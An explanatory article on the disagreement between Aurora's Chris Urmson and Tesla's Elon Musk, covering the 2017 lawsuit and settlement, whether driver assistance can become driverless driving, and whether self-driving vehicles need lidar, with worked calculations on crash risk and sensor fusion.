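# Chris Urmson's disagreement with Tesla and Elon Musk over lidar and self-driving

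## Who is Chris Urmson, and why did Tesla sue his company?

Chris Urmson is a robotics engineer who led the technical work on Google's self-driving car from 2009 to 2016. He is now chief executive of Aurora, whose driverless trucks carry commercial freight. Aurora was still expanding that business in July 2026, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026). Elon Musk is chief executive of Tesla, an electric carmaker that sells a driver-assistance system and wants to turn it into one that needs no driver.

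Musk believes Tesla can gradually improve driver assistance until no human driver is needed, and that cameras are the only sensors a car needs to perceive its surroundings. Urmson thinks driverless vehicles have to be developed separately from driver assistance, and that for now they need radar and lidar as well as cameras. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser light and detecting its reflection.

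Urmson and Musk each sell the approach to self-driving that they argue for. Their companies also fought a short, bitter court case in 2017, which people sometimes mistake for part of the technical argument.

### From desert races to Aurora

Urmson earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and came to self-driving through a series of robot races. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held them between 2004 and 2007, after Congress had called for a third of military ground vehicles to run without crews by 2015. Urmson recalled in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015) that the entrants in the first race, across the desert, covered only 7 miles of a 150-mile course. A year later, several vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley won, and Carnegie Mellon's two entries came second and third. Engineers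 were already working out how to combine lidar with cameras in 2005. Stanford's team had used lidar and machine learning to strengthen the car's camera vision, which let Stanley drive faster than it could have with lidar alone.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, took place on a disused air force base in California, where the cars had to follow driving rules in moving traffic. Urmson was director of technology for the Carnegie Mellon team. Its car, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe named Boss, averaged about 14 miles an hour over some 55 miles and finished about 20 minutes ahead of Stanford, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Racing Wins $2M DARPA Urban Challenge*. The race also introduced a new kind of lidar from Velodyne, a spinning head with 64 laser emitters that took more than a million distance measurements a second. Earlier lidars had mostly scanned a single plane.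 Urmson called the multi-beam sensor "a game changing technology" in *Chris Urmson*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Urmson joined Google's self-driving project when it started in 2009. He became its director in 2013, when he replaced Sebastian Thrun, as Digital Trends reported in *Google's Self-Driving Car CTO is Leaving the Company*. Since 2011 the team had been working on a system for highway driving, which employees switched on at the freeway and monitored until the exit. In 2013 the team decided to build a car that would do all the driving itself, a decision Urmson explained to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson, Director, Self-Driving Cars, Google* (2016). By the time he testified, Google had 56 test vehicles and had logged more than 1.4 million miles of autonomous driving, always with a test driver aboard.

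Google hired John Krafcik, a former Hyundai executive, to take over its self-driving car project as chief executive, and made Urmson chief technical officer. Urmson left in August 2016 and told Reuters he was not sure what he would do next, according to Fortune's *Google Loses A Top Self-Driving Car Executive* (2016).

Urmson then founded Aurora with two people he had known for years, Drew Bagnell and Sterling Anderson. Bagnell, a machine-learning specialist, had met him in 1999 when both were graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. He worked on Boss, co-wrote the technical paper on the car, *Autonomous driving in urban environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues), and later headed the autonomy and perception team at Uber's research centre in Pittsburgh. Anderson had done his doctorate at MIT, and Urmson, impressed by his research, invited him to speak at Google in 2012. Anderson then went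 to Tesla, where he worked on the Model X and on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Aurora Is The Secretive Startup From the Best Minds in Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2017) described a small company with $3 million of the founders' own money, $3.1 million from advisers, and an Audi Q7 that had crossed the country to gather data with a human at the wheel. Aurora planned to design the self-driving system and supply it to carmakers, not to make cars or mass-produce sensors.

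Aurora's founding date is a little uncertain, and it came to matter. *Chris Urmson*, the official biography published by Aurora, gives 2017 as the year the company was formed. A slide deck Aurora prepared in 2018 reads "Founded in late 2016", when Anderson was still on Tesla's payroll.

### Level 2 and Level 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Two of them carry most of this dispute. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a human must watch the road and remains responsible for the car. Autopilot and the supervised version of Tesla's more ambitious product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), are both Level 2. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set places and conditions, and nobody has to stand ready to take over. Aurora chose Level 4 as its target from the beginning. (Level 3 drives itself but may call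 on the human to take the wheel, and Level 5 would drive anywhere at all.)

The level numbers indicate who has to catch the car's mistakes, not how well it drives. A Level 2 car that crosses a busy junction flawlessly a thousand times is still Level 2 if its maker relies on a person to brake when it makes a mistake on the next crossing. Urmson's objection to the step-by-step route starts from this difference between driving skill and responsibility for mistakes.

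The term "Level 4" can be misleading in older documents. When Urmson used it in the Senate in 2016, he was referring to a 2013 scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on which Level 4 meant a fully autonomous vehicle.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it. It is cheap, and it is the only one of the three main sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one or read a road sign. An ordinary camera does not measure distance, so software has to work it out from the images, using cues such as the apparent size of a known object, how things shift as the car moves, or the difference between two overlapping views. Cameras also depend on available light, so they work less well in darkness, low sun or murky air. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2025) reported that in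 May 2025 NHTSA was investigating collisions to find out whether sun glare, fog or airborne dust could blind Tesla's supervised FSD.

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure the distance to an object. If the object is approaching or receding, the echo comes back at a slightly different frequency, and the radar gets the object's speed directly from that shift. Fog, dust and darkness have little effect on radio waves. But conventional automotive radar produces a coarse picture, so it can detect something solid 80 metres ahead without showing clearly whether it is a stopped car in the lane or a sign above it.

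Lidar applies the same idea to laser light. The common pulsed type multiplies the time a pulse takes to return by the speed of light, then halves the result because the light has made the trip twice. A pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled about 120 metres, so the object is 60 metres away. Repeating this a million times a second in different directions produces a three-dimensional map of points that is far finer than radar's and just as good at night. Lidar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, and fog, heavy rain and spray scatter its beam. It also costs more than a camera. Urmson conceded in 2019 that it always would, because chip-making scales up better than mechanical manufacturing, but he saw no technical reason for it to stay expensive.

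Google's cars carried all three types of sensor. In 2015 Urmson described the result as a "partially redundant" model of the surroundings, in which one sensor may still be working where another fails. He and Musk, who has called lidar a crutch, disagree about whether the extra information is worth having.

Tesla has never relied on lidar in the cars it sells, but its present camera-only approach came later than many people suppose:

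- **September 2014 to October 2016:** a camera, a radar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to detect objects a few metres away.
- **From October 2016:** a larger set of cameras, still with radar and ultrasonic sensors. Tesla announced that every new car now had the hardware for full self-driving.
- **2021:** Tesla began to drop radar.
- **2022:** Tesla began to drop the ultrasonic sensors.

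So when Tesla took Aurora to court in January 2017, its own cars still had radar.

### The lawsuit

Tesla sued Anderson, Urmson and Aurora on 26 January 2017 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. Aurora had not yet introduced itself to the public, and many people first heard of it through the lawsuit. Tesla's *Complaint* (2017) is the most detailed account of the affair, but it gives only the plaintiff's side. The case ended before the defendants could file a reply, and no court tested the allegations.

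Most of Tesla's allegations concerned Anderson. He had taken over management of the Autopilot programme in November 2015, in a role Tesla described as non-technical, and his contract barred him from recruiting Tesla staff during his employment and for a year afterwards. According to Tesla, he began secret talks with Urmson in the summer of 2016. In early December he told the company he would leave, and let it believe he might spend more time with his family or start something that would not compete. He agreed to stay until the next Autopilot release, and Tesla alleged that he used those weeks to recruit harder. At least a dozen engineers received offers. On 3 January 2017 three of them said they were going to Aurora, though one later changed his mind. Tesla dismissed Anderson on 4 January.

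Tesla also alleged that Anderson had copied "hundreds of gigabytes" of confidential information to a personal hard drive through regular backups of his work laptop, and had not handed over the backups when he left. It accused him of wiping his company iPhone, erasing files from the laptop and falsifying the dates on others.

Tesla's allegations against Urmson were narrower. It alleged that he and Anderson had agreed to "divide up the world", with Urmson trying to recruit engineers Anderson had picked out at Tesla, and Anderson trying to recruit engineers Urmson had picked out at Google. It also alleged that on 4 January Anderson had taken his work laptop to Urmson's home and opened a document there titled "Recruiting targets". Tesla never described Urmson himself copying or keeping its files. Brooklyn Law School's case summary, *Tesla Motors v. Anderson et al*, blurs this distinction by attributing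 the taking of data to both men.

Tesla sued Anderson alone for breaching his contract and his duty of loyalty. It sued Urmson and Aurora for inducing the breach of contract and assisting the breach of loyalty. It sued all three for interfering with its relationship with its employees and for unfair business practices.

Tesla claimed that Anderson and Urmson took a shortcut because they wanted a payday like those from two recent acquisitions. General Motors had just bought Cruise Automation, a self-driving firm of 40 people, for nearly $1 billion, and Uber had paid more than $680 million for Otto, which was seven months old.

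Aurora rejected all of this the day Tesla filed the suit. In a statement quoted in *Tesla Sues Former Employee and Ex-Director of Google Self-Driving Project* (Korosec, 2017), it called the suit meritless and said it showed "a startling paranoia and an unhealthy fear of competition". Aurora then commissioned a forensic audit of its own computers. It said the audit found no "material" confidential information from Tesla on them, and no evidence that anyone at Aurora had used such information or had access to it. The audit gave Aurora's denial some support, but Aurora had chosen and paid for it, and the word "material" leaves open the possibility that the auditors found minor confidential information.

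### The settlement

The parties settled on 19 April 2017, less than three months after the filing. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, according to the Reuters report in Autoblog's *Tesla settles lawsuit with former head of its Autopilot system* (2017), and Tesla dropped its claims against Urmson and Aurora as well as those against Anderson. Korosec (2017), in *Tesla Drops Lawsuit Against Former Head of Autopilot*, worked from a copy of the agreement and gave the main terms:

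- Aurora would not recruit Tesla employees for one year from 1 February 2017, and would name the former Tesla employees it had already hired.
- Aurora would give Tesla the results of its forensic audit.
- Until 1 February 2018 Tesla could hire an outside investigator to run a second audit of Anderson's and Aurora's computers and cloud accounts.
- Aurora would pay Tesla $100,000.
- Tesla would dismiss the case with prejudice, which meant that it could not bring the same claims again. It could still sue if Aurora broke the agreement.

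Reporters who had read the agreement disagreed about what the $100,000 was for. Korosec wrote that Aurora would pay it to offset the costs of the litigation, but noted Aurora's position that it was for the audit. BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Against Former Head Of Autopilot* also described it as reimbursement for legal expenses. But Crosbie, in *Aurora Systems to Pay Tesla $100K After an Unusual Legal Spat*, understood that Tesla could use the money to cover its own audit. The companies' statements, which Electrek printed at length, do not resolve the disagreement. Aurora said that Tesla had withdrawn "without damages, without attorney's fees" and that Aurora had offered to reimburse a future audit. Tesla said only that "$100,000 was paid to Tesla". The purpose mattered to both companies because Aurora would seem to be conceding something if it contributed to Tesla's legal bill,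 but would look confident if it paid for an inspection. The most likely reading is that the agreement tied the sum to Tesla's costs loosely enough for each company to describe it as it liked.

Tesla and Aurora both claimed to have won, and each had some grounds. Tesla had asked the court for a one-year ban on recruiting and for continuing audits of Aurora's systems, and it got terms close to both. The ban added little for Anderson himself, whose contract already bound him until early January 2018, but it now bound Aurora too. Tesla had also asked for compensatory and punitive damages, but the sum it received was trivial compared with its accusations. Tesla said that the settlement would let it recover "all of the proprietary information that was taken", while Aurora said that it had none of any importance.

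The lawsuit was about staff and data. None of Tesla's six claims required a court to consider lidar or whether driver assistance can grow into a driverless car, and the case decided neither question. Tesla came closest to the technical dispute in a background passage, where it boasted that its customers drove more than a million miles a day on Autopilot and that this gave it far more data than rivals with small fleets of prototypes. People still make that argument. Anderson stayed at Aurora until May 2025, when he left for a senior job at General Motors, within weeks of Aurora's first commercial runs with driverless trucks.

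## Can driver assistance grow into a driverless car?

In 2015, when he still ran Google's self-driving car project, Urmson gave a TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, about the two routes to a driverless car. The conventional view was that carmakers would keep improving driver assistance until cars could drive themselves. Urmson compared this to working hard at jumping in the hope of one day flying. He then described three differences between driver assistance and self-driving systems.

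### Jumping and flying

Urmson's first argument was that drivers become less reliable as the technology gets better. He based it on a 2013 trial in which Google lent its cars to 100 employees who did not work on the project. They got two hours of training and were told to pay attention, because the car could still fail. All of them loved it, including one who had called the idea stupid on the first day. Google then looked at what they were doing behind the wheel. At 65 miles an hour on the freeway, one man turned round to get a laptop out of his backpack, then turned round again for a cable to charge his phone.

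As evidence this is thin. Urmson told one story and did not say how many of the 100 had stopped watching the road.

The next difference was how often the machine has to be right. By Urmson's figures, American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles, so an emergency-braking aid has to step in about that often. A self-driving system makes around 10 decisions a second, or 1,000 a mile, which is 100 million over the same distance. He compared this difference of eight orders of magnitude to the difference between his running speed and the speed of light.

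Finally, he described how each system can handle uncertainty, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. A braking aid cannot act on a guess, because nobody would buy a car that kept stopping for no reason. A self-driving car can instead slow down, get a better view and then respond.

The points about decisions and uncertainty fit emergency braking much better than what Tesla sells today. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates continuously, so it also makes many decisions a second, and it can slow down for something that might be a pedestrian. The eight orders of magnitude also exaggerate the difficulty, because decisions a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same, and most are easy. The point about inattentive people applies to any supervised system, and more strongly to a good one.

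The host, Chris Anderson, brought up Tesla and asked whether its approach was a dead end in which a driver would one day feel safe, climb into the back and come to harm. Urmson said that was exactly right, but that driver assistance could save many lives in the meantime.

### A braking aid that misses half

Four years later, as chief executive of Aurora, Urmson gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a better argument, about engineering and cost. He thought a driver-assistance system that braked for half of the vehicles its driver failed to notice would do as much for safety as the seat belt. Without a driver watching the road, the same car would hit half of the vehicles in its path.

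To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose a driver fails to brake for one in every 100,000 vehicles that require it. If the aid misses half of those, the driver and the aid together fail once in 200,000 encounters. The table gives the expected crashes per million encounters.

| Share of vehicles the aid catches | Crashes with a driver watching | Crashes with no driver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000,000 |
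| 50% | 5 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.0001 | 10 |

To do as well alone as the unaided driver, the aid would have to catch 99.999% of vehicles instead of 50%, which means cutting its misses by a factor of 50,000. But a customer who keeps watching the road gets most of the benefit from the early improvements. Going from 50% to 90% prevents only four more crashes in a million encounters. Urmson thought that a manufacturer with a 50% aid should therefore make it cheaper and put it in as many cars as possible. That would save lives, but it would not reduce false negatives, the real hazards that the system fails to detect. He therefore expected driver assistance and driverless technology to diverge.

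The calculation assumes that the aid is equally likely to miss any vehicle. But the vehicles that people overlook may be harder to detect, in which case an aid that catches half of them would catch more than half of the rest. "Every second car" is therefore a simplification, but the true miss rate would have to be enormously lower for such an aid to be fit to drive alone.

Tesla differs from the supplier Urmson had in mind because it has promised its buyers a driverless car and has kept spending to reduce errors. Cost constrains Tesla in another way, because it chooses a car's computer when it builds the car, years before anyone knows what driverless operation will require. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk said in late 2026 that the HW3 computer, which is in roughly 4 million Teslas, has a hardware bug that cuts its memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's.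 A few weeks earlier, Tesla had skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrades for those cars, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

### A month of uneventful commuting

Fridman also asked whether people would still trust a Level 2 system too much if they knew exactly what it could and could not do. Urmson said that people who had fully absorbed the risks could use one safely, but that this doesn't happen in practice because experience weakens that awareness. He gave the example of someone who commutes 30 miles each way every day for a month without incident. That is 1,800 miles, while Americans drive about 85 million miles, by his figure, for each death on the road.

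A system 100 times worse than the average driver would have one death every 850,000 miles. Over the commuter's 1,800 miles in a month, the expected number of deaths is about 0.0021, so the chance of avoiding a fatal crash is e^(−0.0021), or about 99.8%. With a system as safe as the average driver, the chance is 99.998%. A commuter who started out thinking the two systems equally likely should, after a month without a fatal crash, still see a 49.95% chance of having the worse one. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 2.5 million miles without a death, or nearly 120 years of the same commute.

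An owner can judge a driver assistance system by near misses as well as deaths. Urmson described the pyramid used in aviation safety, which has crashes at the top and near misses and breaches of procedure lower down. The more common events help specialists estimate the risk of the rare ones. An owner who noted every time they had to grab the wheel would learn something in a month, but they would have to be watching the road to notice a near miss.

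He expected technically minded early buyers to resist this false confidence for longer than the mass market would. By 2019 there had already been a spate of people sleeping in their Teslas. Recent crash reports are consistent with his worry but don't prove it. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counted 950 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026. That was about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and crashes had grown faster than miles. But city driving, which is harder, had also risen from 36% to 42% of FSD miles, and a crash count does not show whether the driver was looking.

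Urmson said that he supported active safety systems such as automatic braking, and that people sometimes twisted his position. He also wanted to encourage Level 2 systems that help a driver who stays in charge. But he objected to how companies design and market them, and he worried more about Level 3, where the car may hand control back to the driver.

### Tesla's case for using customers' cars

Tesla's reply is that one owner learns almost nothing about such rare hazards from a month of driving, but a large enough fleet will meet nearly all of them. Tesla (2025) reports that customers had driven 6 billion miles with supervised FSD by October 2025. Over that distance, they would have met a hazard that turns up once in 10 million miles about 600 times. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, would have met it about 20 times in its first 200 million driverless miles.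 Google's test cars would probably not have met it at all in the 1.4 million miles they had covered when Urmson testified to the Senate. Tesla can also find out where its software may have gone wrong whenever an owner brakes or takes the wheel, without paying a test driver.

The owners also pay for the work. On Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, finance chief Vaibhav Taneja said nearly 1.5 million customers were paying for FSD (Tesla, 2026). About 55% of the cars Tesla delivered in North America that quarter came with a subscription. Musk said many buyers were really buying the software "with a car attached". A company that aims straight for driverless vehicles has to rely mostly on investors' money until it can remove the human driver.

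Tesla's approach could also spread quickly. Tesla uses an end-to-end system, one neural network that it trains to turn camera images directly into steering and pedal commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on the July call that adding cities had taken relatively little effort and that he expected the time needed to launch in a new one to fall towards zero. The same software would run the Model Y and the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. In *TSLA* (2025), the transcript of an earlier Tesla earnings call, Musk said that the company had millions of cars on the road that would become self-driving "with a software update".

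This is also the best answer to the comparison with jumping. A car with supervised FSD can already drive a whole trip from one parking space to another. It does the same job as a driverless car but makes too many mistakes, which more data should reduce.

Supervised miles measure the driver and the software together. In the braking example, a fleet of supervised cars would report 5 crashes in a million encounters, but the number that matters for a driverless car is the 500,000. Records of interventions can help engineers estimate that number, but they have to work out what would have happened if the owner had done nothing. Some owners take over because they are nervous or impatient, when the car would have coped. A larger fleet produces more of these cases, and engineers still have to assess each one.

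### End-to-end learning and fixed rules

Urmson agrees with Tesla that a self-driving system has to learn. His *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, from June 2024, uses a lane change to explain why hand-written logic fails. If the gap is small, the right move depends on whether the other driver is slowing down to make room and how soon the exit comes, and nobody can write all of that as rules. Aurora had been using transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on the road since 2021.

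Urmson criticized people "naively attempting to solve self-driving using a pure end-to-end system", who he thought would end up playing "whack-a-mole". A network that learns by imitating human drivers also learns their bad habits. People roll through stop signs, so the network does too, and engineers add code that forces it to stop. Then they discover another bad habit and write another patch, until the code is impossible to maintain. He predicted that any system described as end-to-end would turn out not to be end-to-end in practice.

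Aurora calls its alternative "Verifiable AI". From the start, engineers encode the firm parts of the traffic code, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants that the truck must always obey. Within those limits, the system learns to drive by observing experts. Aurora can check the invariants and explain them to a regulator, which is much harder to do with learned behavior spread across millions of numbers in a network.

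Urmson did not name any company. Tesla fits the description, but Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* lists Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems too. Waabi competes with Aurora in driverless trucks.

Invariants cover only part of the problem. A rule about red lights is useless if the system fails to recognise the light, and recognition is learned. The rule also needs an exception for when a police officer waves traffic through. Urmson acknowledged that the traffic code does not specify how quickly to slow down when another driver cuts in, and crashes often depend on such judgements. Outsiders cannot inspect FSD's code to count the patches. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* described FSD updates as often going two steps forward and one step back. That sounds like whack-a-mole, but Electrek gave no measurements.

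### How Tesla removed the human

Tesla's robotaxis now carry passengers with no employee in the car, using early builds of V15, the next version of the software Tesla sells as driver assistance. Urmson's comparison implied that this was impossible. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the passenger seats, and Tesla began running some cars without them around the end of the year. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised by August 2026. The shared software also counts against Urmson's 2019 expectation that driver assistance and driverless technology would diverge.

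But Tesla had to supplement the software with other safeguards. Employees rode along for most of the first year, and only 380,000 of the 2.5 million paid miles driven by July 2026 were without a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla also restricted where the cars could go. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) described small service areas in six metropolitan regions, with low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (Lambert, 2026) reported a passenger's account that the trip took 70 minutes instead of 10 because the car could not use the highway. Tesla also uses remote operators, and Motorhead found five interventions by them in the US crash reports.

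These are normal features of a Level 4 service, but they are a long way from a software update that lets any Tesla owner sleep while the car drives. In October 2026 Elluswamy said that unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert explained that owners would at first get it by adding their cars to Tesla's managed fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where the robotaxis already operate. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) cautioned that supervised FSD does not make a vehicle autonomous.

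Musk said on the July call that Tesla was expanding cautiously because a single injury would make headlines around the world and provoke regulators. Any responsible developer would start small, but Tesla would have had less need to if it had already learned from billions of supervised miles how often FSD fails without a driver. Urmson was wrong, at least about slow city streets, that driver-assistance software could not be made driverless, but he was right that doing so takes a separate project.

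### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo took Urmson's side in August 2026. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) called the plan to improve driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy "a false summit", a point that looks like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors smooth over some problems without realising it. For instance, an owner might touch the accelerator when the car hesitates at a junction, and nobody would discover that the car would otherwise have stayed there, blocking traffic.

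Like Tesla, Waymo has replaced many small, specialised networks with fewer, larger ones, and it feeds data from its cars back into training. It puts more weight than Tesla does on miles driven with nobody at the wheel, and it uses simulation as well as road driving to cover rare events. Its engineers can simulate a car cutting across three freeway lanes, with surrounding traffic that reacts to what the Waymo does. In a replay of recorded data, the other cars only repeat what they did on the day. Simulation reduces the advantage of Tesla's enormous fleet, though Waymo does not regard simulated miles as a substitute for driverless ones.

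Waymo also rejects pure end-to-end driving. A separate onboard system checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that fail. This checker does a similar job to Aurora's invariants, but it uses AI. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. His claim carries some weight because Waymo had tried the same tools, but he gave no figures for how far they fell short. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour its own head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still produce a faster route.

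A purpose-built driverless system can fail on ordinary roads too. *As AI enteres the real world* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars in 2026, after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and others drove between the cones marking a closed lane in San Francisco. Tesla's customers drive through roadworks every day, so its huge supervised fleet ought to help with this problem. But Tesla's robotaxis largely stay off highways and have not yet had to handle the same conditions without a driver.

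## Does a self-driving vehicle need lidar?

Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers around Austin with no lidar and nobody at the wheel, so a car can drive itself on slow city streets without lidar. Urmson and Musk disagree about harder conditions, such as highway speeds, darkness and dust, and about what a car needs to be much safer than a human driver. Changing his mind would be expensive for either man, because Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar and Aurora has bought two lidar companies.

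### Musk's case against lidar

On an earnings call on 7 February 2018, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked Musk why cameras and radar would be enough when most competitors also wanted lidar. His answer, in Tesla's transcript *TSLA Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, is his fullest explanation. Musk said that roads use painted lines, signs and coloured lights, so a self-driving car has to be extremely good at recognising images, and that lidar cannot read signs. He asked what the point of adding lidar would be once a car's vision was that good.

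Musk called lidar "a crutch" that would drive companies to "a local maximum". In optimisation, a local maximum is like the top of a small hill. A climber who only ever walks uphill may get stuck there, because reaching the mountain next to it means first going down. In the same way, a company that uses lidar to measure distance may soon have a car that drives fairly well, and then have little reason to start again on the harder problem of vision. Musk also thought lidar would make cars expensive and ugly. He acknowledged that he might be wrong and would then look like a fool.

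This reasoning shows that a car needs cameras, which Urmson accepts, but not that cameras are enough. A car with only cameras could read every street sign and still miss a man in dark clothes crossing the road at night.

In the same answer, Musk praised radar because it works through snow, rain, dust and fog, and he was puzzled that anyone would choose to send out light instead.

Musk was blunter at an event for investors on 22 April 2019. According to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019), a report by the trade site optics.org, he called lidar "a fool's errand" and predicted that all other companies would drop it. He objected to lidar in cars, but his rocket company, SpaceX, had developed its own lidar to dock supply ships with the International Space Station.

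Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, reminded the audience that they had driven to the event using their eyes and brains, without shooting out lasers, as Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Karpathy also said lidar had trouble distinguishing a plastic bag from a rubber tyre, which a car should brake for, according to Morris in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*.

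In August 2025 Musk went further and argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said on a podcast that it would be very difficult in the near term to make a camera-only system superhumanly safe. Musk replied on X the same day, 24 August, according to Benzinga's *Uber CEO Says Building Camera-Only Self-Driving System 'Very Difficult'* (2025), "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, and that the ambiguity caused by conflicting sensors was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways.

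The highway claim was wrong. Waymo had already been testing driverless cars on freeways with employees as passengers, and by February 2026 it said its cars had driven a growing network of freeways with no one at the wheel. Its later recall over freeway construction zones shows that it had not mastered freeway driving.

Musk had also been less categorical in private. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes messages he sent to its editor, Fred Lambert, in May 2021, as Tesla began to drop radar. Musk wrote that vision was now so good that radar added more noise than information. He then accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples and got no reply.

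The headline's accusation of lying goes too far. Musk could have believed, without contradiction, that Tesla's low-resolution radar did more harm than good and that a high-resolution one would help. But the messages undercut his broader 2025 claim, because a high-resolution radar can also disagree with a camera. Waymo now uses six high-resolution radars on each car. Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought back a high-resolution radar in late 2023, but Electrek's 2026 coverage describes Tesla's robotaxis as running on cameras alone.

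### Urmson's answer

Urmson had replied to the "crutch" remark as Aurora's chief executive in his 2019 interview with Lex Fridman. He immediately conceded that passive vision can be enough, because people "walk around without lasers in their foreheads" and still drive.

Urmson accepted the word "crutch" for lidar, but only in the sense that the combustion engine was a crutch on the way to the electric car, since any technology eventually gives way to a better one. With about 37,000 people dying on American roads each year, he thought companies should use whatever would bring self-driving cars to market sooner. He found it arbitrary to refuse lasers but accept an 8-megapixel camera. He called lidar, cameras and radar all essential for the near term, because a robust system needs to combine their data.

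Fridman then raised cost, which carmakers usually worry about. Urmson said that a company first needs a set of sensors that works and that its business can afford, and can then drive the price down to improve its margin. He said that aiming for the cheapest sensor was a mistake, because saving money with a $50 sensor is worthless if the system needs a $500 one to work.

When asked whether he expected lidar to get cheaper or Level 4 to become possible without it, Urmson said he expected both in time, but gave no date. He and Musk therefore agree that cameras could one day be enough, but disagree about whether a company should use lidar until then.

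### Why Aurora wants to see 450 metres ahead

Aurora's trucks weigh up to 80,000 pounds and travel at 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres a second. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) puts the range of the company's lidar, FirstLight, at more than 450 metres, which gives a truck about 15 seconds before it reaches an object detected at that distance. The company is aiming for 1,000 metres with the next version.

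A truck travelling at 65 miles an hour stops in about 140 metres if it brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared. On a slippery road, where it might manage only half that rate, it needs about 280. Aurora says conventional pulsed lidar reaches a couple of hundred metres, which is enough for the dry road but not the slippery one. Longer range also gives a truck time to change lanes gently instead of braking. But a car doing 30 miles an hour can stop in 30 metres at 3 metres per second squared, so this argument for long-range lidar barely applies to Tesla's slow robotaxi routes.

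FirstLight is a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW) lidar. It sends out a continuous beam whose frequency keeps changing and compares the returning light with the light it is sending out at that moment, instead of timing separate flashes. In a common version, the frequency rises steadily and then falls. The echo left the sensor earlier, so its frequency lags behind that of the outgoing light, and a longer lag means a more distant object.

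If the truck and the object are getting closer, the echo also comes back at a higher frequency, as it does with radar. That makes the gap smaller while the beam's frequency is rising and larger while it is falling:

- gap while rising = distance effect − speed effect
- gap while falling = distance effect + speed effect

Suppose the frequency changes by 100 megahertz every microsecond. Light takes 2 microseconds to reach an object 300 metres away and return, so distance alone produces a gap of 200 megahertz. If the truck is closing on the object at 29 metres a second, that motion shifts the frequency of 1,550-nanometre infrared light by about 37 megahertz. The lidar therefore measures gaps of 163 and 237 megahertz. Their average gives the distance, and half their difference gives the speed.

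Pulsed lidar works out an object's speed by comparing its position at different times. An FMCW lidar measures speed with each point, so the truck can quickly tell a stopped car from a moving one. This type of lidar also ignores light that does not match its own beam, including sunlight and other lidars' pulses. According to Aurora's *FirstLight Lidar* (2023), nobody sold a suitable sensor off the shelf, so in 2019 the company bought Blackmore, which had the technology. In 2021 it bought OURS Technology to help shrink the optical parts onto chips.

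### What happens when sensors disagree

Musk's question about which sensor wins applies to a system that works out a separate answer from each sensor and then has to choose one. For a measurement such as distance, the system can combine the answers instead. Suppose the cameras put a car 110 metres away with a typical error of 10 metres, and radar puts it at 100 metres with a typical error of 2. The standard method weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so radar counts 25 times as much. The combined estimate is 100.4 metres, with a typical error slightly below 2, which is smaller than either sensor's error even though the two disagreed. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Electrek quoted in reply to Musk, said that every sensor has some error and that combining sensors reduces it.

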